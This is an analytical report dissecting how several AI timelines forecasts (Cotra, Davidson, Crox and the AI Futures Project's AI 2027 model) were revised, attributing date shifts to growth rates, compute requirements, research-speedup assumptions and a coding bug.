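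Crox's second change was to lower the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and could already automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. A system at 2.5% is about 0.6 orders of magnitude along, so full automation should need a little over five orders of magnitude more than 10²⁷ FLOP. The new requirement moved the model's date to 2032 with the old growth rates, and to late 2028 with both changes.

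| | Requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | Requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Old growth | 2040 | 2032 |
| New growth | late 2034 | late 2028 |

Crox published all four dates, so anyone can calculate Shapley values without rerunning the model. The calculation here treats "late" as October and a year given without a month as January. Faster growth moves the forecast 5.2 years earlier if it is applied first and 3.2 years if it is applied second, an average of 4.2. The lower requirement moves it 8 years earlier if applied first and 6 if applied second, an average of 7. The two averages add up to the full 11.2-year shift. If a year without a month is treated as its midpoint instead, growth's share rises to 4.7 years and the requirement's stays at 7.

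Crox wrote that faster growth explained about half of the change, but the share calculated from the four dates is closer to two fifths. He did not run the model with faster algorithms alone. However, the growth rates of algorithms and physical computation rose by about the same amount on a logarithmic scale, so each accounts for roughly two of the 11 years.

Crox's headline date is about 2030, although the model gave late 2028. He did not trust the interactive model to handle slowing growth, so he worked out three scenarios in a spreadsheet. The central one reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one in 2026 and the conservative one in 2035, for an average of about 2030. His "2040 to 2030" revision therefore compares one run of a model with the mean of three scenarios. It is early December 2026 and the aggressive scenario has not come true. Dropping it would raise the average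 to 2031, even if his views on AI had not changed.

Crox and Alexander also disagree about the starting growth rate in Davidson's model, which Crox put at 2.5-fold a year and Alexander at 3.6-fold. Crox listed the website's settings for the period before wake-up: 19% yearly growth in the share of world output spent on chips, 55% in the share of chips used for training, 3% in world output, and algorithmic progress of roughly 1.2-fold. These multiply to 2.3, and he noted that chips improved only very slowly in the model. If computation per dollar grew at Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold a year, the total would rise to about 3.1. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about chips, and almost none about algorithms.

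### Whether one parameter ruined the forecast

Alexander argues that Cotra's forecast would have looked prescient with the correct growth rates for computation and algorithms, and would have come very close with only the algorithmic rate corrected. He cites Crox's result of 2030 as support, describing it as Davidson's model with Epoch's numbers, but Crox had also cut the requirement by almost four orders of magnitude. With Epoch's growth rates alone, the model gave late 2034.

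The claim is better supported in Cotra's own model, where AI does not speed up research. Her model's median was 2052. Under her growth assumptions, with spending levelling off at about $200 billion in the 2040s, effective compute rises by about 13 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2052. The table shows when it would rise by the same amount under other assumptions. These dates are single-value calculations, not medians from a rerun of her simulation.

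| | Spending growth slows after 2025, as Cotra assumed | Physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year after 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | 2052 | 2038 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 2035 | 2032 |

Correcting algorithms alone removes 17 of the 20 years, much as Alexander says, and gives a date of 2035. But correcting physical computation alone removes 14 and gives 2038, so by the same reasoning Cotra's expected slowdown in spending also ruined the forecast. The Shapley value is about 12 years for algorithms and 8 for physical computation. The case for algorithms is stronger because the 2038 date is impossible in practice. Physical computation would have to grow 3.6-fold a year for 13 years, and a single training run would then cost more than the whole world produces in a year. The 2035 date has a milder problem, since it requires algorithms to improve by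 seven orders of magnitude in 15 years.

Faster growth shortens the timeline in Davidson's model far less than a constant-growth calculation would suggest, because growth in the model was already due to accelerate. The largest training run he knew of used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 11.5 orders of magnitude below his requirement. Closing that gap would take 29 years at constant growth of 2.5-fold a year and less than 11 at 12-fold, a difference of 18 years. The simulation's date moved only about five years earlier, because rising investment and AI's own contribution to research had already brought it forward to 2040 in the old run.

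Cotra's ranking of her reasons is also evidence against a single cause. Her top three reasons all concerned what an AI would have to do or how much training that would take, and she reached 2040 without raising the rate of algorithmic progress. The Shapley division of Crox's four dates likewise attributes more years to the requirement than to growth, although his new requirement and her ranking are both judgements.

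A reader of the retrospective doubted that a better estimate of algorithmic progress would have helped at all, and suspected that Cotra would have adjusted other inputs until the date looked reasonable. Alexander answered that Cotra had little freedom over this input because she had found only one suitable study. The reader replied that she could have changed many other inputs, as the reasons in her 2022 revision showed.

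### The 2.5% judgment

The larger share of Crox's revision depends on his weakest estimate, the fraction of AI research that the systems of 2024 could automate, which nobody had measured. Crox pointed to METR tests in which AI systems matched human researchers given about four hours, and to a survey of researchers who disagreed about when automation would arrive. As a rough check, he reasoned that 1% automation should make AI tools worth around $500 a month to a well-paid researcher, a figure that seemed, if anything, low to him. He considered any estimate from 1% to 10% defensible.

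That range moves the requirement by about 1.5 OOMs, or three years at Davidson's two years per OOM. The assumed gap between 1% and 100% matters even more. In his conservative scenario, Crox widened it from six OOMs to eight, which adds four years at the same rate. His estimate also assumes that the relationship between effective compute and automation has the shape Davidson guessed, and he extrapolates that relationship from the bottom 2.5% to the top.

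The new requirement also depends on the new growth rate. Crox estimated the effective compute of the 2024 systems by multiplying their physical computation by three for each year of algorithmic progress since 2022. At the old rate of 1.3-fold, the effective compute of those systems, and therefore the inferred requirement, would have been about eight times lower. The entry for old growth and the new requirement would then be about 2030 instead of 2032, and roughly one more year of the revision would be attributed to the requirement instead of to growth.

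### How long spending can keep growing

Epoch's growth rates describe the past, and spending cannot keep rising at this pace for long. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Three more years of fourfold annual growth would bring this to more than $2.5 trillion a year, about 2.5% of world output using Davidson's figure of $100 trillion.

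Chip supply supports the same conclusion. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the largest training runs keep growing 5-fold a year, they must double their share of the world's chips every year or keep getting longer. Davidson expected that by 2030 developers could raise that share only another 10- to 100-fold. Annual doubling would reach that limit in three to seven years.

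Crox expected the current pace to last until around 2030 at most, because the data centres for the next generation of AI would then cost close to $1 trillion. In his central scenario, the growth of physical computation slows from 4-fold a year to 3-fold in 2027 and 2.5-fold in 2030. Algorithmic progress also slows, but by half as much.

A slowdown delays full automation more when the compute requirement is higher. Crox's central scenario, which requires 2 × 10³² FLOP, still reaches full automation by the end of 2028 because most of the necessary growth comes before the slowdown has much effect. Davidson's original requirement was 10³⁶ FLOP, which even uninterrupted growth wouldn't reach until the 2030s, so developers would have to cover the last few orders of magnitude after the boom had ended. Mertens and colleagues expect frontier progress to slow significantly if computation stops growing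 at its past rate. If algorithmic gains also depend on scale, the delay would be longer than a model with separate growth rates for spending and algorithms would predict.

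## The speedup assumed from partly automated research

Past growth rates for algorithms come mostly from years when humans did nearly all AI research. AI systems now do part of that work, and newer forecasting models assume that their help brings better AI sooner. This assumption can move a date by years because it applies to all the work that remains:

*years until the milestone = years of work left at human pace ÷ average speedup over that time*

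If ten years of work remain, the milestone would arrive in eight years with an average speedup of 1.25x and in five with 2x. Forecasters have had little data to tell such values apart. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) had to rely on guesses in *Timelines Forecast*, which describes the model behind *AI 2027*. Jurkovic thought that the AI tools of 2022–2024 had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster. For the speedup from a Superhuman Coder (SC), he guessed 5.5x and Lifland guessed 8.5x, with an 80% interval from 2.5x to 40x.

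### From faster coding to faster AI progress

"Speedup" can refer to coding, a researcher's whole output, software research or AI progress overall, and these can differ several-fold at the same company at the same time. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked through most of the conversion between these measures for Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

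Researchers also read, plan, discuss and write. Kwa assumed that coding took half their time before AI and that AI sped up nothing else. A standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function, then gives

*growth in a researcher's output = (growth in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 = 2.83*

Research also needs compute for experiments, and faster coding doesn't increase the supply. Kwa used a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, multiplying labour by 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77.

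AI progress also comes from larger training runs. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that algorithms supplied half of AI progress in 2024 and compute the other half. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, a research speedup of 1.77x makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, the average of 1.77 and 1.

The same narrowing appears in forecasts of far more capable AI. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expected a superhuman coder (SC) to make coding about 100 times faster but software research only five times faster. Averaging that 5 with 1, which represents no speedup, gives 3x for overall progress.

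| Speedup of | Anthropic in mid-2026, from Kwa's figures | With an SC, from Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8x (code produced) | about 100x |
| A researcher's whole output | 2.8x | not given |
| Software research | 1.8x | 5x |
| Overall AI progress | 1.4x | 3x |

A company can therefore produce eight times as much code without doubling its pace of progress. Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace is consistent with Kwa's estimate. Kwa's calculation treats every line of code as equally valuable, but AI may write longer or less useful code, so he lowered his central estimate of the gain in researchers' output to about 2.5x.

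The hourly speedup in coding is an even worse guide to the gain in a researcher's total output than the increase in code produced. Kwa asked which hourly speedups could explain an eightfold increase in code. If coding is a poor substitute for a researcher's other work, people spend the time they save on that other work, so the hourly speedup must be about 23-fold. If coding is a good substitute, people code for more hours, and a 4.2-fold speedup is enough. Yet total output rises less with the 23-fold speedup (2.75-fold) than with the 4.2-fold speedup (3.07-fold).

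In the SC estimate, coding takes almost no time, but research is still limited by the time needed to run experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected most of the gain to come from better use of the same chips. A company could give all its chips to its most important team for a while, because that team would have its next experiment ready as soon as the last one finished. They guessed that this would speed up research by 1.5x to 3x, smaller experiments and less waste by 1.2x to 2x each, and more elaborate experiments by 1.1x to 1.5x. Blind spots shared by identical copies of one AI might slow research slightly. The combined estimate was 5.8x, which they rounded down to 5x.

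When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended that method to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), it gave a speedup of 417x, which they considered too high. They used 25x instead, based mainly on surveys, and took the implausible result as a reason to estimate less than 5.8x for an SC.

The survey evidence is also limited. In one informal poll, six AI safety researchers were asked how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier companies, whose research needs more compute. They concluded that making every researcher 30 times faster would make research only about seven times faster, because each hour of thought would have a thirtieth of the compute. The same reasoning with 60% gives about 14 times.

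METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also by Kwa, makes compute an even tighter constraint. It uses Amdahl's law, which applies when the tasks left to humans set the pace. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and labour becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as productive. The model then raises labour to a power between roughly 0.1 and 0.35. Without more compute, automating 99% of tasks makes labour 100 times as productive but multiplies research output only 1.6- to 5-fold.

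### How the speedup entered the models

Cotra's 2020 model had no feedback from AI to research. Davidson added it in his report for Open Philanthropy. As AI takes over research tasks in his model, research speeds up by at least the factor in Amdahl's law. It can speed up further because developers can run many more AIs on the automated tasks than there were people doing them. How much that helps depends on how badly the remaining human tasks hold everything else back. Davidson's best guess for this bottleneck puts the upper limit at 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)³:

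| Share of research tasks automated | Minimum speedup of research | Maximum speedup of research |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 1.95x |
| 50% | 2x | 8x |
| 75% | 4x | 64x |

Even if a forecaster knew that AI could do exactly half of the tasks, their estimate of the speedup would still be uncertain by a factor of four. These figures also cover only the immediate speedup, before research gets harder.

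The forecast date for AGI depends on when AI starts helping with research as well as on how much it helps. In Davidson's model, if the compute requirement for AGI stays the same, a larger gap between that requirement and the requirement for weaker AI makes AGI arrive sooner, because the weaker systems can start helping earlier.

Astral Codex Ten credits this feedback, which it calls recursive self-improvement, with moving the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Davidson gives it less credit. Besides the two years from faster growth in spending, he attributed about six to help from AI systems weaker than AGI, including faster chip design and a richer economy with more to spend on training. His model also lets developers make up for a smaller training run by giving the AI more time to think, which brought his best-guess date forward by about five years. The three effects add up to 13 years,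 more than the ten-year revision, but they overlap and other features of the model delay AGI. Feedback was probably the largest cause of the revision.

The *AI 2027* model relied on feedback more directly. It added up the work remaining before an SC, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace, then simulated that work being done faster as the speedup rose. Lifland's guess of an 8.5x speedup from an SC also raised the simulated speedup at every earlier stage.

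The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model kept the feedback but made it much weaker before full automation of coding. For example, coding speed grows with roughly the square root of the number of coders working in parallel, so work equivalent to 100 times as many coders speeds up coding about tenfold. The group estimated that the weaker feedback moved its date for an SC about two years later. That shift came from correcting how research gets harder and the path of the speedup between today and an SC. The group counted the limit on compute for experiments separately.

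### Diminishing returns to research

Because the *AI 2027* model assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, a lasting doubling of research effort would make software efficiency grow twice as fast forever. The replacement is a semi-endogenous growth model, a type that economists use to describe how research effort turns into technological progress. METR's simplified model writes it as

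*dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)*

where *S* is software efficiency, *R* is research effort, including AI's contribution, and *β* measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate:

*growth rate of S = R ÷ S^β*

If *β* is zero, the growth rate depends only on effort, so doubling the effort doubles the growth rate permanently, as in the old model. If *β* is positive, each improvement makes the next one take more effort. Davidson's 1.25 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort correspond to a *β* of 0.8. At that value, if effort doubles once and then stays constant, software efficiency at first grows twice as fast as before, but growth falls back to its original rate by the time efficiency has risen 2.4-fold.

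The change of equation can move a forecast date substantially. In an invented example, research effort doubles every two years without AI, software efficiency grows steadily as a result, and the milestone is ten years away. AI then provides a constant 2x boost to research effort. The wait falls to 5 years under the old model but only to 8.1 years under the new equation, for any positive *β*. Doubling the effort today gives researchers the effort they would otherwise have had two years later, so the boost can never save more than two years.

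The feedback remains because AI's contribution keeps growing. If AI's boost to effort also doubled every two years, total effort would double every year, and software efficiency would eventually grow twice as fast for as long as that continued. Because a constant speedup provides only a head start under the new equation, lasting acceleration requires a speedup that keeps rising.

Once AI does all the research, effort might rise in proportion to software efficiency. Progress then accelerates without more chips if *β* is below 1, meaning that each doubling of effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares the past growth of software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers and concludes that software has probably grown faster, which would put *β* below 1. But before full automation, the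 tasks humans still do weaken the link between better software and more research effort, so this result is of little use for estimating how fast AI reaches an SC.

METR's simplified model allows *β* to be anything from 0.3 to 1. Its median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032, and setting *β* at 0.9 moves that to 2034. Only slower automation has a comparable effect. The relative importance of labour and compute affects the date much less, because both are growing quickly.

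### The path from today's speedup to the milestone's

Even if forecasters agreed on today's speedup and on the speedup at the milestone, they would still need a curve between the two. In another invented example, ten years of work remain at human pace, and the speedup of overall progress rises from 1x to 5x as that work gets done. If *s* is the share of the work already done, the wait is

*years = 10 × ∫₀¹ ds ÷ speedup(s)*

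The table gives the result for four curves with the same endpoints.

| How the speedup rises | Formula | Speedup halfway through the work | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 1 + 4s | 3x | 4.0 |
| Evenly on a log scale | 5^s | 2.2x | 5.0 |
| By Amdahl's law, as the automated share rises evenly from 0 to 80% | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8s) | 1.7x | 6.0 |
| Mostly near the end | 1 + 4s⁴ | 1.25x | 7.1 |

If the speedup stays low until late instead of rising evenly on a log scale, the work takes seven years instead of five, even though the amount of work, today's speedup and the final speedup are the same. Raising the final speedup from 5x to 10x saves only about one year on either curve. On the log-scale curve, the first half of the work takes 3.4 of the five years because AI helps least early on. A small difference in speedup over the next few years can therefore change the forecast more than a large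 difference just before the milestone.

The *AI 2027* model used the wrong curve by mistake. Call the present speedup *m₀* and the speedup from an SC *m₁*. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to start with the part of the speedup above 1x and multiply it by a constant factor for each equal step of progress:

*intended speedup = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × [(m₁ − 1) ÷ (m₀ − 1)]^s*

Their code left out the step of subtracting 1 and adding it back:

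*coded speedup = m₀ × (m₁ ÷ m₀)^s*

Both formulas start at *m₀* and end at *m₁*, so checking the endpoints would not have revealed the error. With a present speedup of 1.1x and an SC speedup of 8.5x, the intended formula gives a 1.87x speedup in algorithmic progress halfway to an SC, while the code gave 3.06x. If compute supplies the other half of progress at an unchanged pace, ten years of work would take 6.5 years under the intended formula and 5.2 under the coded one. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the bug had made their model's median date for an SC about nine months earlier, so fixing it moved the date later without any new evidence about AI.

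According to the AI Futures Project, the bug explains half of the difference between the old and new speedups on the way to a superhuman coder (SC). The rest comes from a modelling choice, because the curve intended for the old model was also more optimistic than the new one.

That choice is harder to judge than the bug. METR's simplified model gives the intended curve some support. It assumes that the automated share of tasks follows an S-shaped logistic curve as effective compute grows by orders of magnitude. Combined with Amdahl's law, this gives

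*labour speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f) = 1 + (E ÷ E₅₀)^v*

where *E* is effective compute, *E₅₀* is the amount at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation spreads. The part of the speedup above 1x grows by a constant factor with every order of magnitude, just as Lifland and Jurkovic intended. But METR chose the logistic curve mainly for its simplicity, and the formula describes labour before the limit on compute reduces its effect.

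Forecasters lacked a series of speedup measurements over time. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he would rather extrapolate a trend in coding speedup than one in time horizons, if good studies of it existed. In 2026, Lifland and colleagues added a version of the model that extrapolates coding speedup, because they consider the coding speedup of an Automated Coder much less uncertain than its time horizon.

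### Dividing the two years

The December 2025 announcement gives a combined figure of about two years for both corrections. Other published figures suggest how it might divide, but they are inconsistent. If the bug's nine months are half of the interpolation effect, the whole effect is about 18 months, which leaves only six for diminishing returns. But when Lifland corrected the old model for diminishing returns in May 2025, the correction delayed the median by 13 months in the time-horizon version and by eight months in the other version, which started from a benchmark of AI research tasks.

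Adding 18 and 13 months gives 31 months, seven more than the two years. Some mismatch is likely because the May figures are medians of full simulations, while the December comparison uses median-parameter dates. Both corrections also reduce the benefit of AI's help before an SC, so after one is applied, the other has less benefit to remove. It is also uncertain whether half of the difference in speedup causes half of the delay.

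Because of the May correction, the size of this item also depends on which earlier model the forecaster starts from. The two-year delay in the December announcement is relative to the April 2025 model, which did not yet include diminishing returns. For a forecaster who started from the May version, part of that delay had already been public for seven months.

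## The five-year lengthening of December 2025, item by item

The two-year estimate for weaker automation comes from the most detailed public account of a major timelines revision. When the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* in December 2025, Lifland's median-parameter date for a Superhuman Coder (SC) moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project attributed the change to four causes, whose contributions add up to five years. Outsiders can partly check these figures because the old model is simple enough to work through by hand.

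### The model behind the January 2027 date

Lifland and Jurkovic published two versions of their model in April 2025. The December comparison uses the simpler version, which extends METR's trend in time horizons from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland thought that an SC would need a horizon of about six months on real work, but he set the requirement at ten years on METR's tasks, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic set it at six weeks.

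A working year has 2,000 hours, so reaching Lifland's requirement from 15 minutes takes 16.3 doublings. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that every later doubling takes the same time (the exponential case), a 45% chance that each takes 10% less time than the last (superexponential) and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more. The model then adds four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts 1.2 months because companies have better systems internally than they release.

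With Lifland's median inputs, the doublings and the four extra months come to 41 months of progress at the 2024 pace in the superexponential case and 77 in the exponential case. AI's growing help with research shortens these to about 21 and 40 calendar months. Counting from April 2025 and subtracting the 1.2 months gives the dates in the top row of this table. The other rows change only the research speedup.

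| Research speedup | Superexponential | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| As coded | December 2026 | July 2028 |
| With the interpolation bug fixed | May 2027 | May 2029 |
| No help from AI | July 2028 | August 2031 |

The published dates are January 2027 and September 2028, so the hand calculation comes within about two months of both. The calculation leaves out two slowdowns in the original model, which halved the human contribution to progress from about 2028 and halved compute growth from 2029.

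### The critique by titotal

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* followed in December, shortly before the new model came out. The group paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, for finding mistakes.

The most consequential finding came from running the model backwards. The speedup from AI should approach 1x in the past, when AI tools did nothing for research. In the code it fell below 1x about two months before the starting date, which would mean that AI had slowed researchers down until early 2025. The group traced this to the interpolation bug and accepted the correction. It then collected six people's guesses of past speedups and found that the corrected formula roughly matched them. All six worked on the forecast or with the group,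 so the match shows that the formula fits its builders' beliefs but doesn't show whether those beliefs are accurate.

Another objection concerned the superexponential curve. With the model's median inputs, infinitely many doublings take 45 months from any starting horizon. Lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds adds 36 doublings to Lifland's requirement but only eight months of progress, which suggested to titotal that something was wrong with the curve. The group replied that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. That answers the objection, but it also means that the starting horizon, the doubling time and the shape of the curve are not separate inputs. A modeller who attributes a revision to one of them by changing it and holding the other two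 fixed may be testing a combination that no forecaster believes.

The two sides never agreed on how much weight the curve deserved. In titotal's view, the faster progress since 2024 could be a blip or a new, steeper exponential. The group agreed that the recent data were weak evidence, withdrew one of its arguments and called its original reasoning underdeveloped, but still concluded that 45% had been too low. It argued that a sufficiently capable AI would have an infinite horizon. It also argued that progress on long tasks should come more suddenly, because very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, whereas short tasks require many separate pieces of knowledge.

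Lifland tested the curve against his own intuitions by estimating how hard various doublings would be, without first working out what his answers implied. His estimates for horizons between an hour and a month implied that each doubling takes about 7% less than the last. His estimates for horizons between a week and four years implied 30%. He found no equally simple formula that fitted both, so the new model uses a single median rate of 8%. The choice of curve still rests mostly on judgement, and in the old model it made a difference of 20 months.

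The group conceded several smaller points, including that a widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* forecast did not come from the model and contained a separate bug. The second version of the model began by forecasting scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The group agreed that this step had little purpose and removed it. But the group rejected titotal's broader conclusion that people should not base important decisions on a model with so little conceptual or empirical support. It argued that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

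### What the corrections did to the dates

Lifland had already revised both versions in May 2025, mostly at Johnson's suggestion. His appendix to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast lists each change's effect on the median in months. This report adds the labels for the kind of change.

| Change in May 2025 | Kind | Time-horizon version | RE-Bench version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | Structural | +13 | +8 |
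| Superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons | Structural | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | Parameter | +3 | +2 |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | Parameter | −1 | −3 |
| New schedule for staff growth | Parameter | 0 | +4 |
| New schedule for compute growth | Parameter | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | Parameter | +1 | +1 |
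| Sum of the items | | 21 | 13 |
| Published change in the median | | 18 | 15 |

The items add up to three months more than the total in one version and two months less in the other. Lifland attributed this to random variation, since each figure came from 5,000 simulations and was uncertain by a month or two. Interactions between the changes could also have contributed. Two of the changes only widened a distribution, but together they moved the median of the time-horizon version by four months. Both would have counted for zero if the attribution had used the date calculated from median parameter values.

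These changes moved the median of the time-horizon version from August 2027 to February 2029. According to the AI Futures Project, also fixing the interpolation bug moved it to November 2029 and lowered the probability of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The bug fix therefore added nine months, the same as when the group applied it to the original model. That is a little surprising, because the fix overlaps with the correction for diminishing returns. But the May changes also lengthened the wait, which gives any remaining speedup more time to matter, and this seems to have offset the overlap.

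### The December breakdown

The new model's median for an SC was about five years later than the old model's original median of August 2027. Corrections to the old model had already covered 27 months of that distance. The published breakdown doesn't use this intermediate step. It goes directly from the original April model to the new one, using the dates with every input at its median:

| Cause | Years later | Kind of change |
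|---|---|---|
| Updated parameters, mostly for the growth of time horizons | about 1 | Parameter |
| Less help from AI before an SC | about 2 | Structural, including the bug fix |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 | Parameter |
| Compute for experiments added as an input | about 1 | Structural |

By this count, structural changes account for three of the five years and new parameter values for two. The bug fix doesn't fit either category well, because it replaced a formula that nobody had meant to use.

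Slower growth in 80% time horizons than the old median inputs predicted accounts for 0.6 years, most of the first item. The evidence for a slowdown was thin. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 26 minutes when it came out in August 2025, which implies a doubling time of about seven months counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, or about four counting from 1 April, the simulations' starting date. By early December the group had raised its median doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. Using those values and the new 8% rate in the hand calculation delays the old model's date by seven to ten months, so the figure of about a year looks reasonable.

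The third item is that the group now expects the leading company's computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than the old model assumed. This is a parameter change because both were already in the model, even though each new value is a series of yearly figures.

The fourth item is that software progress in the new model requires compute for experiments as well as labour, whereas in the old model it required only labour. METR's simplified model multiplies labour's contribution by compute raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is zero, only labour matters, as in the old model, but if ζ is positive, slower growth in a company's chip supply also slows its algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute an even larger role by making experimental compute the input to algorithmic progress. Slower compute growth then delays longer time horizons through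 both smaller training runs and slower research.

### The order of the changes

The announcement doesn't give the order in which the group made the changes or list any interactions between them, and it refers readers to supplementary materials for details. The listed effects sum to five years, but this doesn't show that interactions are small, because the effects of changes made in sequence always add up to the total. If the group changed each input separately while keeping the others at their old values, rounding could hide a gap, because the sum of four figures rounded to the nearest year can be off by up to two years.

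Slower compute growth and experiment compute almost certainly interact. In an invented example, a milestone is six orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute away. Effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, half from larger training runs and half from better software, so the wait is six years. The forecaster then makes two changes:

- Growth in compute falls by half. If software progress doesn't depend on compute, effective compute now grows by 0.75 OOMs a year and the wait is 8 years.
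- Half of software progress now comes from growth in compute for experiments. With the slowdown, effective compute grows by only 0.625 OOMs a year and the wait is 9.6 years. Without the slowdown nothing changes, because the forecaster has to fit the new equation to the same past growth.

If the forecaster applies the slowdown first, it accounts for 2 years and experiment compute for 1.6. In the opposite order, experiment compute accounts for nothing and the slowdown for all 3.6. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, gives 2.8 years to the slowdown and 0.8 to experiment compute. The real model is more complicated, since experiment compute also limits how much AI coders can speed up research. Even so, "about 1 year" for each item may reflect the order in which the forecaster made the changes more than two separate causes.

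The effect of slower growth also depends on how far away the milestone already is. If the SC arrives in January 2027, most of a slowdown comes too late to affect it. In Lifland's May revision, the new schedules for staff and compute had no effect on the median of the time-horizon version, which was then in 2027, but together added six months to the version with a median of December 2028. The December series may have assumed slower growth from an earlier date. Still, a full year for this item is easier to explain if the group had already applied other changes that moved the SC later.

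The group attributed about two years to weaker automation, but this figure, too, probably includes part of an interaction with the other changes. In the hand calculation, removing AI's help from the old model altogether delays the superexponential date by 20 months, or about 22 if the old slowdown in staff growth is included. Reducing that help can't delay the date by more than removing it, unless the new equations also slow the progress that humans make on their own. But if the longer doubling time and the 8% rate are applied first, AI's help brings the date forward by up to 28 months, so reducing it could cause a two-year delay.

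The bug also accounts for less of this item than the published nine months. That figure is the change in the median of the full simulation, which mixes different curves. In the hand calculation, fixing the bug adds only about five months on the superexponential curve that the breakdown uses, compared with ten on the exponential curve.

### Other starting points

The group gave a range of 3.25 to 5 years for the lengthening because the old model has two median-parameter dates. The lower figure starts from the exponential case. The five-year breakdown can also explain this smaller change if it includes the old model's switch from an exponential to a superexponential curve. That switch makes the date 20 months earlier, and the four published items then make it about five years later.

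The group preferred the superexponential starting point because the new model is superexponential at its median parameters. This is right for isolating the four causes, since it keeps the curve roughly the same on both sides of the comparison. It is less suitable for describing how much later the old forecast became, because Lifland had considered the two curves equally likely.

The comparison could also reasonably start from the other version of the old model, the RE-Bench version, which Lifland wrote in May 2025 that he gave significantly more weight. Its original median was December 2028, and the new model's median was in 2032, between three and four years later. The group chose the time-horizon version for its simplicity, which made the lengthening look larger than it would have from the RE-Bench version.

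The median of the distribution and the median-parameter date moved by similar amounts, although the breakdown explains only the second. The new date was also well within the 80% interval of the original time-horizon version, which ran from October 2025 to 2039. The new model gave a 9% chance that an SC would arrive before the old median.

### The authors' own medians

The builders' own forecasts moved less than the model did. The AI Futures Project's record of their medians for AGI, in the sense of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), shows when they changed:

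| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | not given | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | not given |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

These moves aren't strictly comparable with the five-year shift in the model's SC date, because TED-AI is a later milestone than SC. The model also leaves out how AI could help design and build hardware and affect the wider economy, which is why Lifland placed TED-AI earlier than the model did.

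The corrections also used up part of the allowance for mistakes that Lifland had built into his own 2030 median for an SC. He kept a smaller allowance for the new model, which he considered better tested, and added some time for possible training data shortages, which the model doesn't represent separately.

Kokotajlo's adjustment to the model's output is harder to determine because two copies of the announcement describe it differently. In the AI Futures Project's copy, he kept the model's median and only widened the distribution. In the forum copy, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he moved everything one year later, which put full coding automation in 2030 instead of 2029. Both copies date the forecast to 30 December 2025. His judgement therefore added either nothing or a year to the model's median, depending on which copy is used.

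### Better modelling or new evidence

The AI Futures Project wrote that improvements to its modelling had changed its views more than new empirical evidence had. The breakdown broadly supports this for the model's date. The two structural items, which are modelling changes, account for three of the five years. Only the 0.6 years from slower growth in time horizons clearly come from new data. The other 1.4 years come from slower projected growth in compute and staff, which could reflect either new information or more careful thought about old information. Even if all 1.4 years count as evidence, the total from evidence is two years.

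That margin depends on the order of the changes. If most of the year assigned to experiment compute belongs to slower compute growth instead, and the slowdown counts as evidence, the two sides are about equal. But the 0.6 years may overstate how far the data pointed towards later dates. That figure reflects only 80% horizons, and the group noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had done well at 50%, a result the model didn't include.

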